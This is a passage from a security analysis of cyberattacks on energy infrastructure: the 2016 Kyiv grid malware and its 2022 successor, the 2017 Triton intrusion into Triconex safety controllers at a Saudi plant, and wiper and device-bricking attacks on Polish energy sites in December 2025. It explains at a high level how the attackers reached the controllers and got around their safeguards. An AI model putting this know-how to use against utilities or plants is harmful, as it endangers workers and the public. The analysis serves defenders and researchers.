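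Other parts of the malware were also poorly finished. When Salazar and colleagues ran one module against real equipment, it switched an ABB device in testing mode but had no physical effect on two generations of Siemens devices. It misread some replies, and its developers seem to have tested it only on equipment they knew the victim owned. The attackers had also targeted hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended, according to SecurityWeek. The short outage is therefore a poor guide to their aims.

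### Slowik's reconstruction

Slowik's 2019 account has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Intended effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers | Lines lose power | Recovered code, logs and the outage itself |
| Blind the operators | Staff lose their screens and remote control | Recovered code |
| Disable the relays | Lines have no protection when power returns | Recovered code, but the place in the order is an inference |
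| Let staff restore power | Excess current damages equipment | Inference about intent |

The last step depends on the response to a blackout, when staff who have lost their screens hurry to send crews to close breakers by hand. Closing a breaker is one of the riskier operations in running a grid. A transformer can briefly draw several times its normal current when switched on, a line may have an undetected fault, and two parts of the grid may be out of step, as in the Aurora test. Without a working relay to reopen the breaker, an excessive current can continue until other protection acts or equipment burns out. According to an estimate in the report that SecurityWeek quotes, the outage could then have lasted "months or longer", because large transmission equipment is hard to replace.

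The launcher started the first two steps on a timer, so the code establishes their order. The launcher did not start the relay tool, which someone could have run before the breakers opened, during the outage or afterwards. The plan makes sense only if the relays were meant to be disabled when the power came back. Dragos's published summary of the paper therefore uses the phrase "most-likely intention" for the tool's purpose.

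The wiper's timing fits this account poorly. In the copies that Slowik examined in 2018, the wiper was set to run two hours after the attack on the breakers began. Staff had restored the power by then, so the computers would have failed after the hurried restoration was over. The attackers may have expected a much larger outage that would take longer to repair, which fits the number of systems they targeted. The modules that shut down the utility's control program would also have taken away some of the operators' control from the start. Still, staff in Kyiv never faced the sequence that Slowik describes, though the attackers might have achieved it with better luck and better code.

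Even if the tool had disabled the relays, it might not have caused damage. Slowik acknowledged that transmission systems have many other safeguards, and a backup relay of a different make would not have shared the flaw. Crews closing breakers by hand at the substation might also notice that a relay has stopped and restart it. And many restorations never produce a current high enough to need a relay.

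### Other readings of the attack

A year before his reassessment, Slowik had classed the relay tool as a means of impeding recovery. The relays also carry measurements and commands within a substation, so disabling them would have made it harder for operators to regain control. On this reading, the tool served much the same purpose as the wiper, and the attackers wanted a longer blackout. But staff could get around a loss of remote control by going to the substation, as they did. Disabling the relays would have added most to the attack if the aim was to remove protection.

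Salazar and colleagues suggest another way the malware could have caused damage. One module rapidly opened and closed a breaker three dozen times, which may have been meant to wear out the breaker or harm the equipment connected to it. This would not have required disabling a relay. But the attackers could set some modules to keep breakers open and others to open and close them repeatedly, and the researchers did not have the configuration files from the attack, so they do not know exactly which breakers the malware switched in Kyiv, or in what pattern.

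The attack may also have been a trial, a possibility ESET left open in its announcement, which Information Security Buzz reprinted. A trial would explain why the attackers used an elaborate set of tools to cause a one-hour outage. It would less easily explain why they used a wiper, which destroyed evidence and gave the victim a strong reason to investigate.

Dragos also raised its estimate of how long outages from such malware would last, from hours or perhaps a few days in 2017 to months in 2019. The 2019 estimate assumes that the attack destroys equipment, so the difference comes almost entirely from the fourth step, for which there is the least evidence. A later Dragos paper, *Stuxnet to CRASHOVERRIDE to TRISIS*, groups the Kyiv attack with Stuxnet and Triton as attempts to undermine a process rather than merely stop it. The paper applies the same interpretation more widely but adds no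 new evidence about Kyiv.

Slowik's account is the best explanation of why the attackers wrote a relay tool. It is a reasonable inference about their aims, but no published orders, messages or confession confirm it.

### A relay missing at the wrong moment

Utilities can tolerate relays that are occasionally out of service because faults on any one line are rare. If a relay is out of service for three hours a year, at a random time, it is unavailable for 3 of 8,760 hours, or about 0.03% of the time. If its line has one fault a year, a fault would occur while the relay is out about once in 2,900 years. That fraction of time, treated as a probability of failure on demand, would fall in the SIL 3 band.

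If an attacker chooses the three hours to be those in which staff restore power after a blackout, the relay's average availability over the year is the same. But the relay is certain to be unavailable if closing a breaker sends too much current down the line, and the restoration makes such a current more likely than on an ordinary night. The yearly average therefore no longer applies.

In Slowik's scenario, the attackers needed only to cause a blackout and disable the protective relays before the utility's staff responded. The staff would then have created the danger themselves by restoring power as they are supposed to, whereas Stuxnet directly created the dangerous pressure at Natanz.

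The loss of the operator screens could also have kept staff from learning that a relay had failed. Normally, a relay that stops responding disappears from the control room's display or raises an alarm, and staff can leave the breaker open until someone restarts the relay. A second relay of the same model would help little, because it would have the same flaw.

### The 2022 successor

In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders found a new version of the malware at an energy company. According to ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022), the attackers had prepared the operation for at least two weeks and scheduled it for 8 April. MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023) records that defenders discovered it before it could run and that it had no impact. An ESET researcher told TechTarget that the malware could have cut power to more than two million people.

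ESET attributed the new version with high confidence to Sandworm, a group that Salazar and colleagues place within Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Analysts also blame Sandworm for the 2015 blackout. Dragos calls the team behind the 2016 attack Electrum, and Slowik thinks the team may previously have built industrial tools for Sandworm.

The 2022 version was much narrower. It was a single program that used one of the original four communication standards, and it had no tool for disabling relays. Its code listed its targets, 68 circuit breakers that were apparently in three substations, so the attackers must have known the company's equipment in detail before they compiled the program. They also brought separate programs to wipe data on three operating systems.

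The newer version was also better made. The 2016 version ignored replies and broke the rules of the communication standard, so monitoring software could have detected it by its odd behaviour. The newer one checked the replies, followed the normal sequence and sent commands at a tenth of the speed. Salazar and colleagues conclude that to detect it, a utility would have to check whether the commands made sense, for example whether anyone had a reason to switch so many breakers at three substations at once.

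They compare some of its switching to the Aurora test, but the resemblance is slight, because by their own analysis the program sent each breaker one or two commands and then stopped. Opening 68 breakers would also not necessarily bring down a national grid. In the same researchers' simulations of a large North American network, it was more likely than not to survive the loss of about 100 devices or fewer, although customers could still lose power locally.

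The missing relay tool is weak evidence against Slowik's reading. If disabling protection had been central to the 2016 plan, we might expect the developers to have tried it again, since they had more than five years to correct a small mistake and did correct others. But they may have been short of time, as Salazar and colleagues suspect from the way the targets were written into the program, or they may not have wanted to show investigators everything they had. They also had less need for an indirect way to break equipment in wartime. The next cyberattack to cause a blackout in Ukraine came in October 2022, while missiles were striking infrastructure across the country, and the attackers sent their commands through the utility's own control software.

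## The Triton intrusion at a Saudi petrochemical plant

Less than eight months after the relay tool in Kyiv failed to reach its targets, intruders at a refinery and chemical complex in Saudi Arabia got their own code into the controllers of a safety instrumented system (SIS). The plant tripped in June and August 2017, but only the second trip led to the malware's discovery. The US security company FireEye named it Triton, Dragos called it TRISIS and the US Department of Homeland Security called it HatMan. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022) describes it as the first publicly reported malware to target an SIS.

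Much of the public record comes from Julian Gutmanis, an Australian industrial security specialist who led the first outside team to investigate while working for a large oil and gas organisation in Saudi Arabia. He described the case at a conference in Miami in January 2019 and later in an interview with Rhysider for the podcast Darknet Diaries. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) covered the conference talk.

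### Which plant it was

Gutmanis has confirmed only that the victim was a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. E&E News used unpublished documents and interviews with mostly anonymous sources to identify it as Petro Rabigh. The state oil company Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical set up the Red Sea complex as a joint venture. Vice credits E&E News with publishing the name first, and Hart Energy and SecurityWeek have since named Petro Rabigh too.

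The US indictment, dated June 2021 and unsealed in March 2022, does not name the refinery. The British government placed it in Saudi Arabia, according to Hart Energy. In October 2022, Jeffries and colleagues wrote for MITRE that nobody had confidently identified the victim and that no company had come forward. Still, there is a good case that it was Petro Rabigh. On 14 August 2017, ten days after the second trip, a Saudi financial news site reported that the company had resolved a "brief outage".

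### The trip in June

According to Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, the attackers first broke into the company in 2014. He told Rhysider that they went straight for the industrial networks, studied the safety system and left, then came back in 2017 with a tool made for it. The indictment covers a much shorter period, from May to September 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Prosecutors may have charged only what they could tie to one defendant. Some of the earlier activity may also have been someone else's, since investigators found other malware at the plant and E&E News reports traces of a group that analysts link to Iran.

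On a Saturday evening in June 2017, during Ramadan, a safety controller from the French company Schneider Electric's Triconex line took part of the complex offline. Nothing else seemed wrong.

Gutmanis and Schneider gave conflicting accounts of what happened next. Gutmanis said that the plant called in Schneider, whose staff collected logs, checked the hardware and fixed what they took to be a mechanical problem. Schneider replied that it had nobody on site, and that the customer removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California, which found no fault and returned them. Removing the processors had cut their power and cleared their memory, so the laboratory could not tell that an attack had caused the failure.

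This procedure would have been sensible for a random hardware fault. A worn component is still worn when it reaches the laboratory, but malicious code in working memory disappears when the power goes off, and the processor then passes every test. Schneider's engineers found that the processors could still perform their safety function. The random-fault model depends on tests revealing faults, but powering off the processors to test them had removed the only evidence of one.

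Gutmanis called the June investigation insufficient and pointed to several warning signs, including a failure at a time when few engineers are normally on site. These signs were easier to recognize after August. A single needless trip is ordinary for a safety system, and the manufacturer had reported to the plant that the parts were sound. The attackers learned that they could make a serious mistake without anyone finding them. Gutmanis said they ran their programs several more times before August.

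### The trip in August

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, part of the plant shut down again. (Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August.) This time six Triconex controllers had failed together. They protected equipment including the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, which handles hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill within moments at high concentrations. Only a small crew was at work because Friday is part of the weekend in Saudi Arabia. According to E&E News, the control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

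The controllers' logs showed that someone had sent changes to the controllers, although nobody had approved any for a Friday night. The crew traced the changes to an engineering workstation that someone had connected to remotely. Even so, the people who asked Gutmanis to join a conference call about the outage described a mechanical problem and told him not to worry. He asked a few questions, heard about the shutdown systems and the strange logins, and wanted to get on a plane at once. Schneider again gives a different account, in which the customer suspected a cyberattack in August and a Schneider engineer responded within four hours.

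The outage was expensive. Gutmanis said each affected part of the site was down for a week or more, and MITRE also reports an outage of more than a week. The managers had restarted the plant by the time Gutmanis's team arrived.

### What the investigators found

Gutmanis and his colleagues began with the controllers. They could not read the program back from a controller, but Schneider's engineering software could compare the running version with the engineers' copy. The comparison showed differences in the inputs and outputs. At that stage Gutmanis thought a remote attack was the least likely explanation. He suspected an employee or one of the many contractors then working on the site.

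The team turned to the engineering workstations, where one of its members, Naser Aldossary, noticed a folder named after a brand of printer. He asked the engineer beside him whether the plant had any such printers, and it had none. The workstation also held Triton, a program that posed as Schneider's tool for reading controller logs. The investigators copied the workstation's disk and memory. When they looked at the machine again, the attackers had deleted the files.

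The plant's firewalls had recorded both successful and failed connections, so the team could match the attackers' sessions with the times when files appeared on the workstation. The team traced the connections back through a buffer zone, which was meant to keep the office and control networks apart, to the gateway that staff used for remote access. Gutmanis said the plant had a secure design on paper but had configured the firewall badly.

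The investigators were working beside running units whose safety controllers they did not trust. Aldossary recalls walking outside and wondering whether he should be breathing the air. According to E&E News, there was also a worry that the intruders had left behind code that would act when they lost their connection. To keep their access after the plant introduced login codes sent by text message, the attackers changed the phone numbers on some accounts so that the codes came to them.

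Gutmanis's team recommended a full clean-up by an outside company, and the plant hired FireEye. Someone then uploaded the malware to a public scanning site, where paying users could download it. Dragos came across a copy in mid-November, without knowing about the Saudi case, and warned the US government. FireEye published its first report on 14 December 2017.

### Three processors and a key

A Triconex controller contains three processor modules. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that all three run the same program and vote on the result in every cycle. If one module's result differs from that of the other two, the controller treats that module as faulty and takes it out of service. This two-out-of-three voting inside a single controller guards against random errors, such as a flipped bit in one module's memory. If all the processors fail, the cards that drive the valves can move to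 a preset safe position by themselves.

An advertisement that Rhysider plays in the podcast credits these controllers with over 600 million hours (about 68,000 years) of operation without a failure on demand. That record is evidence about failures from worn and defective parts, but it contains almost no information about what happens when someone rewrites the program.

A physical key switch protected the controller's program from being rewritten. The controller rejects program changes when the switch is in the "run" position and accepts them over the network when it is in the "program" position. Someone has to turn the key in person. Dragos judged that leaving the switch in the "run" position would have made the attack substantially less likely to work.

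Six controllers at the Saudi plant had their key switches in the program position. The probable reason, according to Rhysider, is that the controllers were about a ten-minute walk from the control room. To make a change, an engineer had to walk there to turn the key, return to make the change, and then go back to restore the switch. Some evidently skipped the last trip. The control room received alerts about the switch every day, and the staff cleared them each time. The safeguard relied on people who gained nothing visible from using the key properly.

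The attackers also needed to be able to reach the controllers over the network. Dragos notes that many plants connect the SIS to the same network as normal control because sharing wiring and data saves money. A firewall that lets data out of the SIS but blocks incoming instructions would be safer. Engineers would then have to go to a dedicated computer to change the safety program, although they should seldom need to.

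### A foothold in the controller's memory

The attackers used the engineering workstation to look for controllers with the key in the program position. They then sent those controllers a program through the channel that engineers normally use. They could do this because they had reverse-engineered Schneider's proprietary protocol and rebuilt it in their own software.

The attackers' program exploited a flaw that Schneider did not know about, which let them write to the memory that holds the controller's firmware, the built-in software beneath the program that plant engineers write. According to Cisco, loading a new safety program does not wipe this memory. A restart would have removed the attackers' code, but plants almost never restart their safety controllers, and some run for over ten years without one.

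Once installed, the code did nothing until it received a particular signal. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for FireEye, calls it a passive implant. Until the signal came, the controller was supposed to keep working and respond to engineers as usual. After that, the attackers could read and change the controller's memory and run more of their own code. The implant gave them a way back into the controller, and they would have sent the instructions for the valves later.

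Dragos concluded in its 2017 report that Triton exploited no flaw in Schneider's products and replaced the safety program directly, but it had not received two of the malware's files at the time. Schneider's investigators found the flaw and the hidden code, and presented them at a conference in January 2018. They also found that the attackers had tailored everything to the plant's controller model and firmware version. This limited the danger to other sites and suggests that the developers had a similar controller to practise on.

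### Why voting gave no protection

The three processors check one another, but they cannot check whether the safety program is what the engineers intended. When an engineer changes the program, one download supplies all three processors, because processors running different programs would soon produce different outputs. An attacker who can send a download can therefore change the program on all three at once.

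If the altered program ignores the pressure limit, each processor reads the pressure correctly and runs the program correctly, and all three vote not to trip. In the reliability calculation, β is 1 for this kind of change, so three processors give no more protection than one. The same workstation could also reach six controllers, so the common cause extended to several protective systems that a designer might have counted separately.

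Bad-data detection in power grids is also vulnerable to coordinated false readings. Both methods are very good at finding a component that has gone wrong by itself.

### Why the plant tripped all the same

Jeffries and colleagues, citing FireEye's analysis, write that the SIS shut the plant down "when code validation failed". This probably means that the processors compared the code they were running, found a mismatch, and treated it as a fault. If one download changes all three processors alike, the attack should have gone unnoticed. In a later summary, Dragos blames "a minor coding error" in the malware. Such an error could have left the three processors in different states even though they had received the same download.

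The voting rule suggests that the mismatch was more than one odd result, because a single disagreeing module would have dropped out and the other two would have kept the plant running. Either more than one module was affected, or the controller responds more severely to mismatched code than to a mismatched output. Either way, the controller no longer had a reliable majority, and it failed safe.

Designers chose that response with hardware faults in mind. An SIS that cannot confirm it is working correctly trips the plant, because a missed shutdown may kill people, which is worse than the money lost in a needless one. The controller does this whenever its processors disagree, whatever the reason, so the rule also worked against a cause that nobody had planned for. The relays in Kyiv had no equivalent. When a relay stops responding, its line stays in service without protection.

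However, the comparison detected a discrepancy only because the attackers made a mistake that caused their code to behave differently across the three modules. The comparison also did not expose them by itself. When the controller failed safe in June, the plant found no cause and started up again.

### How far the attackers got

To cause an accident, an attacker would have had to complete several steps, and there is evidence for only some of them. News reports nevertheless often say that Triton defeated the safety system.

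| Step | Did the attackers complete it? |
|---|---|
| Control an engineering workstation | Yes |
| Run their own code in safety controllers | Yes, at least briefly |
| Keep it there without a trip | Not in the controllers that failed; unknown for others |
| Stop a controller from tripping when needed | No sign of it |
| Push the process into danger | No sign of an attempt |

Triton's only known effects on the plant were trips, which is how an SIS is supposed to fail. Dragos noted in 2017 that compromising the security of an SIS does not necessarily compromise safety, as long as the system still performs its function or fails safe. This fairly describes the evening of 4 August, when the compromised SIS tripped the plant.

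It is less convincing for the weeks before. If the hidden code was present in any controller during that time, the controller's probability of failure on demand (PFD) depended on what the attackers decided to send and no longer on its components, and no failure rate could express that. The attackers had not defeated the SIS, but they had come close to being able to choose when it would work. Jeffries and colleagues report that researchers have since confirmed in test environments that the malware can do what its design suggests.

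Disabling the SIS would not have caused an accident by itself. In the reactor example, a control failure that the alarm does not catch happens about 0.01 times a year. Without the trip, and ignoring the relief valve, each of these failures would cause an accident, so the rate would be once a century instead of once in 350,000 years. Over two months, the chance of an accident would still be only about one in 600. An attacker who wants to cause an accident also has to create the dangerous condition through the normal control system.

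The Saudi attackers may have been able to do that. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin’s War* (2022) states that they also targeted the plant's normal control system, and investigators told E&E News that the attackers had got into it. If the attackers controlled both systems, a dangerous pressure and a failed trip would no longer have been independent events. Relief valves and other mechanical barriers would still have been in place, and Dragos expected such layers to prevent the worst outcome in most cases.

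### What the attackers wanted

Nobody has recovered any code that the attackers would have used to operate the controllers after taking them over. Every theory of the attackers' intent is therefore based on what they built and how they behaved.

FireEye considered three possible motives. The attackers might have wanted to shut down the plant and cost its owners money, to remove the protection so that an ordinary fault could turn into an accident, or to remove it and cause the dangerous condition themselves.

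Dragos initially thought malware of this kind would most likely be used to cause a shutdown, because that is much easier than causing damage. Almost any noticeable change to an SIS will stop production while engineers look for the cause. To cause damage, an attacker has to know the point at which the process becomes uncontrollable without the SIS and whether some other barrier would still hold. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn all this through a network alone.

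The argument about difficulty is sound, but it fits this case poorly. The attackers had already caused a shutdown in June and could have repeated it whenever they liked. Instead, they kept trying to install code that would leave the controllers apparently working, which would not help them shut the plant down. Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator* quotes FireEye as concluding with "moderate confidence" that the attackers were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. The US Justice Department similarly alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to keep the safety systems from functioning while making them appear to operate normally.

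Lee has gone further and called Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people". The SIS at this plant protected workers from toxic gas and explosions, so whoever set out to disable it must at least have accepted that people might die. The code does not support the stronger claim that killing was the purpose. Krotofil thinks that someone who wanted to shut down a refinery for a very long time would choose this kind of attack, with casualties as a consequence. She studied the programmers' work for months, and also suspects that they may not have clearly understood what the code could lead to, or may have thought of it as a test.

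Two other explanations do not require the attackers to have decided to destroy anything in 2017. One is that they wanted a capability to hold in reserve. Sources told E&E News that the attackers meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment, and US intelligence officials have described Russian hackers preparing in a similar way for a crisis with the United States. The other is that they were practicing for attacks elsewhere, and Gutmanis has suggested that the plant may have been a "testing ground". This would explain the choice of target, which otherwise puzzles observers because relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving that year.

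Lee has also mentioned economic motives, such as unsettling investors before Saudi Aramco's planned share offering, but he presents them as speculation. The attackers were most probably building the means to cause serious damage. It is unknown whether anyone had decided to use it, or when. This cannot be determined from the malware, because the same code could be intended for an attack, kept in reserve or used as a test.

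### Who was responsible

Many people suspected Iran at first. It was a rival of Saudi Arabia, analysts blamed it for wiping tens of thousands of Saudi Aramco's computers in 2012, and the plant's network contained traces of an Iranian group. But Iranian hackers had little record of getting into complicated industrial control systems, and Krotofil says that investigators soon ruled Iran out.

In October 2018 FireEye attributed the intrusion to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics (TsNIIKhM) in Moscow. The attackers had used an internet address registered to the institute, and someone at that address had been following news about Triton. One of the attackers' tools contained a nickname that led to a person connected with the institute. FireEye expressed "high confidence" that the institute was involved, but acknowledged that it had no specific evidence that the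 institute had written Triton itself. It inferred that the institute had done so from the expertise of the staff.

The US government was more definite. Willkie's *OFAC designates Russian institution responsible for Triton malware cyberattacks* (2020) reports that the Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020 under a 2017 law on America's adversaries, and held it responsible for building the tools behind the attack. In June 2021 a grand jury in Washington indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, and the Justice Department unsealed the charges on 24 March 2022. He faces two counts relating to damage to an energy facility, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and one count of conspiracy to commit computer fraud. Soon afterwards the Treasury also sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders. No court has tested the evidence.

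Lee declined to name a country when he spoke to Rhysider. He argued that private companies' "high confidence" would often count as low or moderate confidence in an intelligence agency, and that naming a single culprit hides the contractors and allies through which governments work, though he did not dismiss FireEye's findings. His caution was reasonable when FireEye's report was the main public evidence. The sanctions and the indictment have strengthened the case considerably, because the US government has sources that private companies lack, although it has published only part of what it knows.

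### What the group did next

The attackers continued their efforts after the discovery. According to the indictment, between February and July 2018 they researched US refineries that resembled the Saudi one and tried unsuccessfully to break into the company that owned them. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos, which calls the group Xenotime, reported in 2018 that the group was active at several facilities outside the Middle East and was targeting safety controllers other than Triconex. Willkie says the group reportedly probed at least 20 American electric utilities in 2019.

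In April 2019 FireEye announced that it had found the group at a second industrial site. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that the intruders were in that network for almost a year before they reached an engineering workstation for the SIS. They spent that time exploring and moving through the network, with little sign of ordinary espionage. Jeffries and colleagues report that the intruders at the Saudi plant took at least a year to get from the office network to the SIS. Slowik observed in SecurityWeek (2019) that, apart from Triton, the group relied on publicly available tools, some of them modified. Defenders thus had a long time to notice fairly ordinary hacking.

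*Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, a March 2022 joint advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the Department of Energy, found no indication that these actors had intentionally disrupted any US energy infrastructure. The same month, the FBI warned that Triton remained a threat and that the group was still targeting energy companies worldwide, according to Packet Storm's *Feds Allege Destructive Russian Hackers Targeted US Oil Refineries*.

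### Schneider's response

Schneider issued a security notice in December 2017 and described the flaw in its own product at a public conference the following month, which Dark Reading called unprecedented for a maker of industrial controls. Gutmanis complained that his team had shared its findings with Schneider, received nothing in return, and learned of Schneider's results from the conference talk. Schneider said the plant had told it to communicate only with FireEye. The Justice Department later thanked Schneider for its help and its efforts to inform others.

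The company released a patch and offered to check customers' controllers for the malware and remove it. According to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, customers have needed a support contract for this service since February 2019. Dragos noted in 2017 that newer Triconex models require the controller and the workstation to authenticate each other, and no longer have the built-in emergency accounts that an intruder could discover in older models.

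Plants keep safety controllers for decades, so many owners still depend on the key. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the key from the switch and lock it away, and to set up an alarm that appears on the operator screens whenever a controller is in the program position. Staff at the Saudi plant had been clearing such an alert every day.

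## The December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of frost and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The same day they tried to erase the computers of a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, attacked a manufacturing company, and stopped a turbine at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. No customers lost electricity or heating.

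Most of the public evidence comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (January 2026) covers the farms, the large plant and the manufacturer, and its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) covers the smaller plant. The attackers did much of the damage by logging in with passwords that nobody had changed since installation, whereas the Triton group had needed a previously unknown flaw to get into its target's safety controllers.

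### What the attackers damaged at the farms

A wind or solar farm feeds its power into the grid through a substation, where a transformer raises the voltage to 110 kilovolts. These substations usually have no staff. The regional network operator monitors and controls each one through a remote terminal unit (RTU), which sends readings to the control centre and passes commands back to the substation's equipment. A firewall connects the site to the internet and serves as the gateway for remote maintenance.

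The attackers came in through that gateway, which at every site accepted logins from anywhere on the internet with only a password. CERT Polska could not establish how they got past it, because the attackers reset the gateways afterwards and destroyed the logs. Some gateways had known flaws that went unfixed for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them. If so, the shared password was a common-cause failure across sites that were otherwise largely unconnected.

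| Device | What it does | What the attackers did | Safeguard not in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTU (Hitachi) | Links the substation to the control centre | Loaded corrupted software, so that it restarted endlessly | Signature check; changed password |
| RTU (Mikronika) | Same | Erased its files | Changed password |
| Protective relay, at two sites | Detects electrical faults and isolates them | Erased files, so that it shut down and could not restart | Manufacturer's recommended setup |
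| Operator screen | Shows the state of the substation | Erased data | Changed password |
| Serial device server | Connects equipment that uses serial cables to the network | Reset it and made it unreachable | Changed password |

The attackers had automated at least part of this work. Their tools went through the devices on a network in order, and when an attempt on one device failed, they skipped the remaining devices in that part of the network. A single well-protected device may therefore have protected the devices after it.

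### Safeguards that nobody had switched on

A digital signature lets a device confirm that new software comes from its manufacturer. Hitachi Energy had added a signature check to its RTUs, but only the newest of the four software versions at the sites included it. Engineers had to switch the check on, and it was off in every affected unit that offered it. It is uncertain whether the check would have helped, because those units also had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it, but the attackers would at least have had to know about the flaw and use it.

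The relays came with a file-transfer service switched on and a built-in account for it. If the installers had followed Hitachi's recommendations, the relays would have disabled that account automatically, and the attackers could not have used it.

The operator screens provide the best evidence that such measures matter. If a screen's computer still had the installer's standard password, the attackers logged in and erased the computer. If the password was different, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. This is close to a controlled comparison because the attackers and the kind of machine were the same, although a company that changes one password may well be more careful in other ways.

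A reliability calculation would not have revealed any of these omissions. A relay with its factory account still active detects short circuits as well as any other, so it would pass its proof test. According to Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, such gaps are common at small sites partly because these sites are built on tight budgets, depend heavily on remote access, and are often too small for security regulations to apply.

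### Why the power stayed on

Without the RTUs, the network companies could no longer monitor or control the farms. The farms kept generating power because RTUs carry readings and commands but do not run the turbines or solar panels. Dragos explained in SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* that most industrial devices stay in their last known state when communications fail.

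This is the opposite of the Triconex rule of tripping when in doubt. It suits a wind farm, where a weak mobile signal would otherwise stop production. But it also means that a network company needing to disconnect a farm quickly would have had to send someone there.

The two sites with damaged relays were in more danger, because the attackers left equipment there without its usual protection against short circuits. The attackers in Kyiv had tried to do this and failed. CERT Polska reports no short circuit, and no sign that the attackers in Poland planned a switching operation that would have made one more likely.

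The attackers' access might also have let them stop the farms from generating. CERT Polska cites analyses showing that even the loss of all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of Poland's output. Poland lost almost three times as much, 3.3 gigawatts, in May 2021, when human error at the Rogowiec substation tripped ten units of the Bełchatów power plant. The *Final Report on the local power grid incident in Rogowiec (Poland) substation* from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, describes that as a local incident, which makes the analyses CERT Polska cites credible. Their conclusion applies only to 30 farms on one winter day, and Dragos warns that similar access to many more sites at once could have a different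 result.

Politicians gave conflicting accounts of the danger. A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout, but Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the transmission network had never been under threat, according to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (July 2026) states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, whereas CERT Polska gives nearly half a million as the number of the large plant's heating customers. The engineering evidence supports Tusk's statement about the grid, which makes the threat to heating the more serious concern.

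### The large heat and power plant

Intruders were in the large plant's network between March and July 2025. They showed a particular interest in its industrial control systems and copied the database of staff login details. Intruders were in the network again late in the year. CERT Polska thinks they were probably the same people but could not confirm it.

On 29 December they sent a wiper to the plant's computers. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security program had placed decoy files on the machines and was monitoring them for changes. When the wiper began to alter the decoys, the program stopped it on more than 100 computers where it was already running. The attackers modified the wiper and tried again that afternoon. ESET, whose product was protecting the computers, found three versions from that day and thinks all of them probably failed.

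No legitimate program has a reason to change a decoy file, so the defenders could detect the wiper without knowing anything about it in advance. A decoy file does not help the plant run, and an engineer planning only for random faults would have no reason to add one. This safeguard was switched on, and it is the clearest example at the Polish sites of one designed with an attacker in mind.

In a summary of its findings, CERT Polska states that the attackers aimed to cut off the heat, but it is less clear how erasing computers would have done this. ESET found nothing in the wiper that targeted industrial equipment, though it says other parts of the operation may have.

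The manufacturing company seems to have been a target of opportunity. The wiper used there was a different program, a script that CERT Polska believes was written largely by a language model. It overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but its method took longer than overwriting the whole file.

### The turbine that a contractor was thought to have stopped

At about seven that morning, a steam turbine and the process water treatment system stopped at the smaller plant. Contractors were doing maintenance, and the owner assumed their engineers had made a mistake. Staff soon had the plant running again, and the owner reported the interruption for information only.

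This conclusion would have been reasonable on most days, since maintenance mistakes are far more common than attacks on heating plants. But CERT Polska knew about the attack on the wind farms that morning, so it assumed from the start of its investigation that the heating plant had been attacked too. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, has narrower reporting requirements. If the owner had not shared its explanation, the stoppage would probably still be attributed to a contractor's error.

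Some of the damage doesn't fit that explanation well. According to plant staff, someone had stopped the programmable logic controllers and locked them with a password. Someone had also reset ten network devices, changed their passwords and made them unreachable, so quickly that it suggested an automated tool. CERT Polska does not say when the staff noticed each of these changes, and people trying to restart a turbine in midwinter have little time to consider what caused them.

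The repair removed evidence, as it had in Saudi Arabia. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The attackers were still in the network when staff began the recovery at about 7:30, and they stayed until after 10:00, when they wrecked the device through which they had entered.

That device was a controller with a built-in cellular modem, and a laboratory could not recover anything from it. CERT Polska first suspected that someone had left it exposed to the internet, but ruled this out. It then learned that the plant used the device to communicate with the regional network company over a private cellular network that admits only that company's SIM cards.

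From there the investigators traced the attack back to one of the wind farms. The attackers had taken over the farm's firewall and then its cellular router, which was on the same private network as the heating plant. That network was the only connection between the farm and the plant, and it let any device contact any other. From 18 December the attackers searched the network, found the plant's controller, and logged in with the factory-default password. They spent the next week exploring the plant, and on Christmas Day they connected to three of its controllers.

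The network company required control data to travel over a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a substation to reach the company's systems, and the farm had complied. But no requirement covered the router's administration page, which the attackers could reach from the firewall. The installer had changed the router's password, and nobody knows how the attackers got past it.

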